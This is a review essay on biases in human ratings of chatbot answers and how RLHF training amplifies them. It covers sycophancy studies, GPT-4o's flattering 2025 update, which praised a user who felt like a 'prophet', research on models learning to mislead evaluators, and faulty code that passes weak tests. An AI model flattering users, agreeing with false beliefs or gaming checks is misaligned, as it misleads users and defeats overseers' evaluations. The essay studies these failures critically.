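An Arena vote only records which answer the voter liked, so a voter who prefers long, cheerful answers isn't making a mistake. But raters asked whether an answer is correct can be wrong. When researchers know the right answer, they can count these errors and test whether raters make more of them when a false answer sounds confident, is long or agrees with the rater.

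### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with five now-outdated models, including Llama 2. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some outputs, a hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain as if it didn't know the topic, to use complex language, or to use simple language. Other outputs had no such instruction. Paid raters then marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

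The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out cases where the model refused the request.

| Manner | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Raters found factual errors less often than the researchers did in every style, and the gap was widest for assertive texts. The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive texts as cautious ones, while the raters found them in less than a third as many. Complex language, which the researchers had also expected to impress people, made little difference to how many factual errors the raters reported.

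The researchers' column is rough, because they checked only about 60 outputs in each style and, as they admit, were not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed content as well as tone, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be false. But a flat claim such as "this is illegal" is easier to fault than "this may be illegal in some places", so the change in content should have led raters to report more errors in the assertive texts, not fewer.

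The raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

In another test in the paper, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output that the model had written for a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that raters form a general opinion of a text first and then find errors to match. Raters may have judged hesitant texts in the same way.

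### What models know and what readers think they know

A confident manner would be a useful guide to correctness if chatbots sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and answers with a high probability are more often correct. These probabilities could help a chatbot match its tone to its chance of being right, but users normally see only the text.

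Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches people. They gave 122 people exam and trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers scored the estimates using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

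People also overestimated how often the models were right, but that finding is less telling. The researchers had chosen questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to better answers would have guessed too high however carefully they read. Guessing too high in this way can't explain the low AUC, because adding 20 points to every estimate would not change the order of the estimates.

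In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers had no explanation, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). Arena's voters also favour longer answers, but the extra words in those answers may have been useful.

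Readers trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own probability. They kept only the estimates people gave when the two happened to match, such as when the wording was "I am not sure" and the probability was low. These estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

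Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, though. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Raters can also look like good judges of accuracy simply because the model's output signals when to doubt it.

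### "I'm not sure, but"

The exact words that introduce an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on none of the answers introduced with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgements, and small differences between phrases mean little.

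*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic setting. 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong for four questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

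| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person made people agree with it less and answer correctly more often. The researchers had placed the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It still helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any loss of trust useful.

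Expressing doubt at random could do harm if the AI were more accurate. In the first-person group, people got 52.0% of questions right when the AI gave a wrong answer with doubt, compared with 43.6% when it gave a wrong answer without doubt. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. These differences are rather uncertain, but if they held elsewhere, random doubt would reduce people's accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

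The evidence that first-person doubt had a stronger effect than impersonal doubt is weak. A stronger effect might suggest that people were responding to the system as if it were a person, since the word "I" is a human-like cue. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw no doubt, but the two doubt groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared doubtful with plain answers within each group, the pattern reversed. Agreement fell significantly with impersonal doubt, from 84.7% to 70.9%, but the fall with first-person doubt, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

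Participants more often took "I'm not sure" as a sign of the system's own limits, and "It's not clear" as a sign of a hard question or conflicting sources. So someone could reasonably trust a system less after the first phrase than after the second without thinking of it as a person. Ratings of how human-like the system seemed were about the same in all the groups that saw it.

People were less willing to reuse the system that expressed doubt in the first person (2.91 out of 5) than the one that never expressed doubt (3.25). But they were 72.8% correct with the system that expressed doubt and only 63.9% correct with the other, so an evaluator who ranked the two by willingness to reuse them would favor the one that left people less accurate.

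### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. They used 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had already picked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then used logistic regression, as Arena does for style, to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

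Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though any single feature changed a 50% chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. In a more direct test, the researchers paired well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the corrections, but not reliably.

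Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, but a simple weight for agreement can't distinguish this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Part of raters' apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for correct answers.

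### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal advice has no answer key, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relied on the judgment of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of the four chosen posts to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o had disagreed. In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that sided either with the writer or with the forum. GPT-4o wrote the forum's side by rewriting its own reply in the same style, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to side with them or against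 them.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the AI took their side.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People thought the supportive replies were better, and they also came away with a better opinion of their own conduct. These results may be connected, because someone persuaded by a reply that they were right will also think the reply was correct. The advice would then have changed the standard people use to rate it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises other experiments with a similar result, in which agreeable models made people more certain and more extreme in their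 views, and people rated those models as less biased.

The live chat is weaker evidence that raters made a mistake than the imagined quarrels are. The researchers deliberately picked ambiguous conflicts, and no crowd had judged them. The opposing chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were, so some people who rated it lower were probably right to. None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, so the gap in ratings combines any liking for support with a dislike of condemnation.

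*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that dislike of an objective chatbot affects ratings more than liking for a flattering one. Participants talked to an objective chatbot, an ordinary one or one of two flattering ones. The objective chatbot scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the more flattering of the two. For trust, it scored about half a point less than the ordinary one. But the flattering chatbots did not score significantly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 commonly used models took the writer's side in 51% of the Reddit quarrels where the forum's users had not.

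Open flattery can lower people's ratings of a chatbot. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies on a scale from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth mostly fell too, except in quarrels with family or partners, where it rose again for the most extreme flattery. Raters may therefore notice obvious flattery but overlook subtler agreement.

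### A seeming person or a general shortcut

A chatbot's manner could mislead a rater in two ways. The rater may respond to the chatbot as they would to a person, trusting it because it sounds sure or rating it kindly because it took their side. Or the rater may use a shortcut they would also apply to an unsigned leaflet, such as taking firm wording or length as a sign of knowledge, or agreement with their own view as a sign of truth. Removing the chatbot's name and pronouns might weaken the first response but would not affect the second.

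Length is more likely to sway raters because they take it as a sign of quality than because it makes a system seem human. Steyvers and colleagues cite research on peer review in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even when they contained the same information. People wrote those reviews, but the extra length didn't make their authors any more human. Hosking and colleagues' experiment can't show which explanation holds for assertiveness, because they never varied who or what seemed to be speaking.

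Cheng and colleagues came close to a proper test of whether an AI's agreement sways people mainly because it seems to come from a person. In their first experiment, half of the replies had the warm, casual tone of a close friend and half had a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on the rated quality of the reply or on whether people felt they had been right in the quarrel. In the second, everyone read machine-like replies, but some people believed that a person had written them. This belief raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, much as in other studies of source labels, but it did not make supportive replies sway people's view of the quarrel significantly more. These results suggest that agreement does not work mainly by seeming to come from a person, because the friendly tone or the human label should then have made it more persuasive.

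This favours the general shortcut, but a moderate social effect could have gone unnoticed, because an experiment with 800 people can reliably detect a difference between two such effects only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Even the machine-like replies may also have triggered a social response, since they addressed the reader as "you" and judged a story told in the first person. On Nass's account, language and attention to the user are enough to do that.

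To separate a general mental shortcut from a social effect, a study could present the same statements either as a chatbot's reply or in an unsigned leaflet clearly printed before the reader said anything. Some statements would be true and others false, and each would be worded firmly or hesitantly. The researchers would record readers' opinions beforehand to identify which statements matched them. They would then count both the false statements that readers accepted and the true ones that they rejected, so that they could calculate sensitivity (d′), which distinguishes poorer judgement from a general readiness to believe. If firm wording impaired judgement as much in the leaflet as in the chat, the cause would be a general shortcut, while any extra impairment in the chat would be a social effect.

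Such a study would need to be large. Suppose firm wording makes people more confident in false statements by 0.4 standard deviations in a chat and by 0.2 in a leaflet. If each person makes one judgement, the study would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting the difference between chat and leaflet.

### Raters who check

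Accuracy can outweigh manner when people have a way to find the right answer and use it. Hosking and colleagues cite a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. Although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, people preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. That is worrying, but it also means that people usually didn't prefer the chattier, longer answer.

The medical experiment gives stronger evidence because Kim and colleagues assigned people at random. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, people without access to it were right 64.7% of the time, while those who saw its answers with no expression of uncertainty were right only 33.0% of the time. Both groups could search the internet, but 92.9% of people without the AI did so, compared with 19.1% of those who saw its answers. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, since people without the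 AI spent less time on each question (about 1.6 minutes, compared with 2.1). Those who saw the AI's answers seem to have searched less because the answers looked complete.

People may also overstate how much they checked. Those with the AI said they had used its linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but based on the records, they clicked a link for only about a third. Some had read only the link titles.

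It is less clear how much expertise protects a rater. Hosking and colleagues counted more errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, while their raters reported fewer. But the raters were judged against the researchers' own count, so this can't show that the researchers were immune to an assertive tone. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear advantage for people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly (AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest), but self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise. A fairer test would give specialists and lay people the same errors in firm and hesitant wording, and let only some participants look things up.

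## What happens when biased ratings are used to train models?

When developers train a chatbot on raters' choices, even a slight bias towards warm or agreeable answers can become much stronger in the finished chatbot.

### How choices become training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has several versions, but the basic steps are these:

1. A chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses one.
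2. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. They want chosen answers to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

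In the second step, training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Arena uses the same function σ to turn a difference in strength into a probability, so this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to single answers instead of whole chatbots. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected one a 1. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would move the scores towards the rater's choice.

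As on Arena, the formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. If raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, the loss is lowest when the warmer answer gets 0.5 more reward, because σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The reward model is working correctly when it does this, since it is trained to predict what raters choose.

### How selection amplifies a preference

In an invented example, the reward equals quality plus half of warmth. Quality and warmth vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest reward. The table shows how many standard deviations the kept answer is above the average answer.

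| Answers to choose from | Warmth | Quality | Quality if selected on quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 2.34 |

The best of 64 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The reward has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, so the kept answer is on average 2.34 × 0.5 ÷ 1.12, or about 1.05, standard deviations above the mean in warmth. Its quality is 2.34 ÷ 1.12, or about 2.09, standard deviations above the mean, which is about 0.25 lower than if the developers had selected on quality alone.

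When two equally good answers differ in warmth by one standard deviation, raters in this example choose the warmer one only 62% of the time. Yet about 87% of the kept answers are warmer than average. Quality has also risen a lot, so developers who compared the chatbot only with its earlier version would see a clear improvement and might miss the loss.

Most training adjusts the chatbot itself instead of picking from 64 answers, but the effect is similar. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k·r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward score, and k sets how strongly training favours answers with higher scores. Raters who choose the warmer answer 62% of the time favour it by odds of about 1.6 to 1. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either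 answer before training, k = 2 makes it favour the warmer one by 2.7 to 1.

The example assumes that warmth and quality are unrelated, but when a user is wrong about a fact, the agreeable answer is false. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average than the corrections.

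They then kept the highest-scoring of several freely written answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selection therefore makes a chatbot more truthful in most of these cases and less truthful in a large minority. The effect also depends on the chatbot producing both truthful and sycophantic answers. If it almost never agrees with a particular false claim, there are few sycophantic answers to select.

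Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They didn't test this, but Arena's voters and users who press a thumbs-up button do judge answers to their own prompts.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) argues that training a chatbot on people's preferences can make it less human-like, even when people wrote all the answers being compared. People sometimes write curt or rambling replies that few readers would choose. A model that imitates people perfectly will write some of these too, and training on preferences will make them rarer. This fits the finding that people slightly prefer answers that sound less human-like.

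### Training on users' reactions

Ordinary users supply far more feedback than paid raters can. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that people can attach to its replies. The researchers built a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to versions that gave the heart reward no weight, a small weight or a larger one.

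The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The researchers read the replies and found that the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell too. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart when they end a conversation happily, which probably explains why a farewell scored well.

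Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The other replies, including correct but unexciting ones, count as failures. Meta's reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

A similar signal contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In a case described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful".

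The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no test that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

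OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. None of the release checks tested specifically for it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

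OpenAI's user tests typically measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people choose, and how much they use the chatbot. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The test could show that users liked the new version, but not whether they had a good reason to.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Feedback such as a thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read a reply, before they have acted on it.

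### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Training on approval might also make mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. After training on rewards meant to imitate human approval, the models were right about as often as before, but evaluators approved their work more often. With a reward model built from Arena votes, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

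Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story. These conditions prevent a model from learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

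Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. But they re-ran only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether people would still accept more of the remaining wrong answers.

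Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said cutting texts short is common, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check a long document. This reasonably describes some rating work, such as marking two texts for seven kinds of error in under three minutes. But the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention these limits. Its result is best read as a warning about training on judgements from people who can't check the facts, not as an estimate of what RLHF usually does.

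### Training a model to be warmer

In these cases, many things about a chatbot change at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only its warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in the style of the new replies. The training didn't use raters' preferences, so the experiment tests how extra warmth affects a model, regardless of what caused the warmth.

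The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, so these are large increases. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions.

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
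|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. Even the lower figures would matter to someone who asks a medical question while upset.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did about as well as the originals, and in some cases better, so the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A developer who relied on standard tests of general knowledge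 and mathematics would have missed most of the harm, because the warm models matched the originals on those tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. For example, if GPT-4o softened some corrections while rewriting, the models would have learned to soften corrections too. The researchers checked 50 rewritten messages against the originals for such changes, but a sample that small could miss occasional ones.

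The harm from warmth training may depend on which warm replies a model learns from. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant weakening when they tested refusals. To test whether warmth itself was responsible, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, which reduced the problem. In ordinary friendly conversations, a warm reply usually also goes along with the user, so a model has few examples that show the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on replies that disagree kindly, as a skilled therapist might.

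### Training a model to seem human

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) made human-likeness itself the goal of training. They see uses for it in role-play, such as simulated patients for doctors to practise with. They used GPT-5 to find traits that separated the human witnesses from the machines in transcripts of Jones and Bergen's imitation games, which produced a list of 16 statements. To score a conversation, GPT-5 rates how well each statement fits, and a formula computes a weighted sum of the ratings. Brief, casual replies have the largest weight, followed by small typing errors and uneven punctuation.

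The researchers had several models play patients, scored the conversations and formed 7,175 pairs in which one conversation was clearly more human-like than the other. They trained seven models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. In the final test, 69 people played doctors, talked to two simulated patients at a time and said which seemed more human.

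The HAL version of the model Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, the untrained version won 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini won 34.3%. These rates combine results against different opponents. The paper's Elo ratings imply that the HAL version would beat the untrained one about 55% of the time, and the published totals imply that the two were compared only 108 times. With so few comparisons, an advantage that small could easily be due to chance, so the evidence of improvement is weaker than the overall win rates suggest.

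When 55 of the raters explained their choices, 24 mentioned natural conversation and 22 mentioned brevity, while 17 counted excessive politeness or formality against a chatbot. Their idea of a human-like patient has little in common with the warm, validating style that Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to use. Nobody asked the raters which chatbot gave better answers, so HAL doesn't show that raters reward human-likeness when they judge quality. Hasan and colleagues found no consistent loss on tests of emotional intelligence, but didn't test factual accuracy. Leaving out details may make a chatbot realistic as a patient but dangerous as an adviser.

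### Checkable tasks and written principles

Developers can reply that human ratings are only one part of training. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For mathematics and code, a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply the reward, and a friendly tone doesn't affect either one. When Wen and colleagues trained models to give correct answers instead of to win simulated human approval, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people much less often.

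Adding a reliable measure of quality to the reward helps even if the ratings stay biased. In the example with 64 answers, suppose the developers average the old reward with a score that measures quality exactly. The new reward is quality plus a quarter of warmth. The kept answer is 0.57 standard deviations warmer than average instead of 1.05, and the quality loss falls from 0.25 to 0.07.

Training on automatic checks instead of ratings works only where a check exists. A chatbot may learn algebra from a proof checker but still learn from ratings how to answer someone who has quarrelled with a sister. Checks can also be too easy. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and after training it wrote faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

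Written principles can also cover advice and tone. But a person or a language model still has to judge whether an answer follows them, and a language model may have learned people's biases from its training. The authorship label affected the judgments of the 13 models that read Queneau's stories more than it affected people's. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. The rule gave OpenAI a clear reason to call the update's sycophancy a fault, but it didn't stop the training from producing it.

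Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. The proof assumes that developers can reliably detect both the agreement and the false belief. They can do this for a trivia question with an answer key, but for the quarrel with the sister they would first have to decide who was in the wrong.

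## Which changes to an evaluation make human judgement more reliable?

Developers would have less bias to correct in training if raters made better judgements. Evaluators can help by, for example, hiding an answer's style, asking more specific questions or hiring experts. Any of these changes may fail to reduce the bias it targets, or may also remove something useful, so evaluators should measure the bias before and after the change.

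### Measuring the bias first

A suitable experiment starts with questions that have known answers. The evaluator writes four answers to each question, one for each combination of correct or wrong and plain or warm. Each rater sees one of the four, chosen at random, and rates its accuracy out of 10. The average ratings in this table are invented.

| | Plain | Warm | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
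| Correct answer | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong answer | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

Here, warmth raises ratings of wrong answers three times as much as ratings of correct ones, so correct answers lead by 2.2 points instead of 3.0. If warmth had added 0.8 points to every answer, the lead would have stayed at 3.0.

This can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a warm chatbot is right 80% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time. The warm chatbot averages 6.96 and the plain one 6.70, so the less accurate system ranks higher. If the warm chatbot had been plain, it would have averaged 6.40.

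It is also harder to detect that warmth raises ratings more for wrong answers than for right ones than to detect that it raises ratings on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and each person rates one answer, an 80% chance of detecting the average effect takes about 200 people, and the same chance of detecting the difference between wrong and right answers takes nearly 800.

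Writing the four versions is the difficult part. An evaluator can't just train a model to be warmer and compare its answers with the original's, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also made more mistakes. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a way to match the correct and wrong versions. A language model first answers the question in its own style. The researchers then give it two answers from a dataset and ask for two responses in that style, identical except for the essence of the answer. They also instruct the model to discard anything in its original response that bears on which answer is right. This should work well for short answers, but a long explanation of a wrong answer also needs wrong reasoning, so the two versions will differ in more than the answer.

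Rewrites meant to change only the manner of an answer also need to be checked for changes in content. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific ideas in different styles, and people who compared 320 rewrites with the originals found that 93.1% kept the scientific substance. Even a 7% failure rate could distort the results. If 7% of the warm rewrites of wrong answers also corrected the mistake, each would gain about 2.2 points, which would raise the average for warm wrong answers by about 0.15. That increase, which warmth would not have caused, is about an eighth of the effect in the table.

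### Rewriting answers in one neutral style

An evaluator can also rewrite every answer in the same plain style before raters see it. This can remove jokes, compliments and other habits that style control misses, because style control estimates the effects only of features that someone has counted. Rewriting also makes a favourite model harder to recognise.

If 7% of rewrites change the content and the failures are independent, about 13% of comparisons will include at least one altered answer. The failures may also favour one system, because a rewriter that clarifies muddled explanations gives the most help to the system that writes more of them.

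Rewriting can also remove useful information. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, readers judged answers more accurately when the expressed doubt matched the model's own probability, and a rewriter that makes every sentence sound certain would remove that doubt. Rewriting therefore suits evaluations of factual accuracy, but not evaluations of whether a worried patient would understand the answer and read to the end.

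The four-version experiment can also test the rewriter. After rewriting, warm and plain versions should get the same ratings, and correct answers should still score about three points higher than wrong ones. If that gap shrinks, the rewriter has probably damaged the content.

### Asking about accuracy and manner separately

A quicker remedy is to ask raters to score accuracy and manner separately. Raters who like an answer's tone can then credit it under manner, and may be less inclined to reward it under accuracy. The second rating adds a few seconds per answer.

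The evidence suggests that raters struggle to keep the two apart. The five ratings that customers gave Jamie, the human-like service bot, rose and fell almost together. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar problem among people who evaluated language models' answers over several rounds. They reduced a long list of criteria to a few overall impressions, and sometimes treated groundedness as if it meant depth. They were most satisfied with long, well-structured answers that had many references, even when the answers contained errors they hadn't noticed. Misunderstandings persisted after the researchers simplified the task.

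People may judge more reliably when the questions are more concrete. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a person and a language model both rated the tactics that chatbots used to persuade people. Their ratings correlated at 0.91 for calls to action and 0.88 for naming sources, evidence and numbers, but at only 0.61 for rapport and 0.29 for "collaborative framing". They disagreed on collaborative framing partly because the language model marked a chatbot down for moralising, while the person mostly didn't mind moralising unless the chatbot was openly hostile.

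Raters are likely to answer "Does the answer name a source?" more consistently than "Is the answer trustworthy?" But the first question is narrower, since a chatbot can name a source that doesn't support its claim. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the questions.

An evaluator can easily test whether separate ratings reduce bias. The evaluator could show the four versions to two groups, with one giving a single overall rating and the other rating accuracy and manner separately. If separate ratings help, warmth should raise the second group's accuracy ratings less than the first group's overall ratings. But some of that difference could arise because the first group was free to count warmth as part of quality, so a third group should rate accuracy alone.

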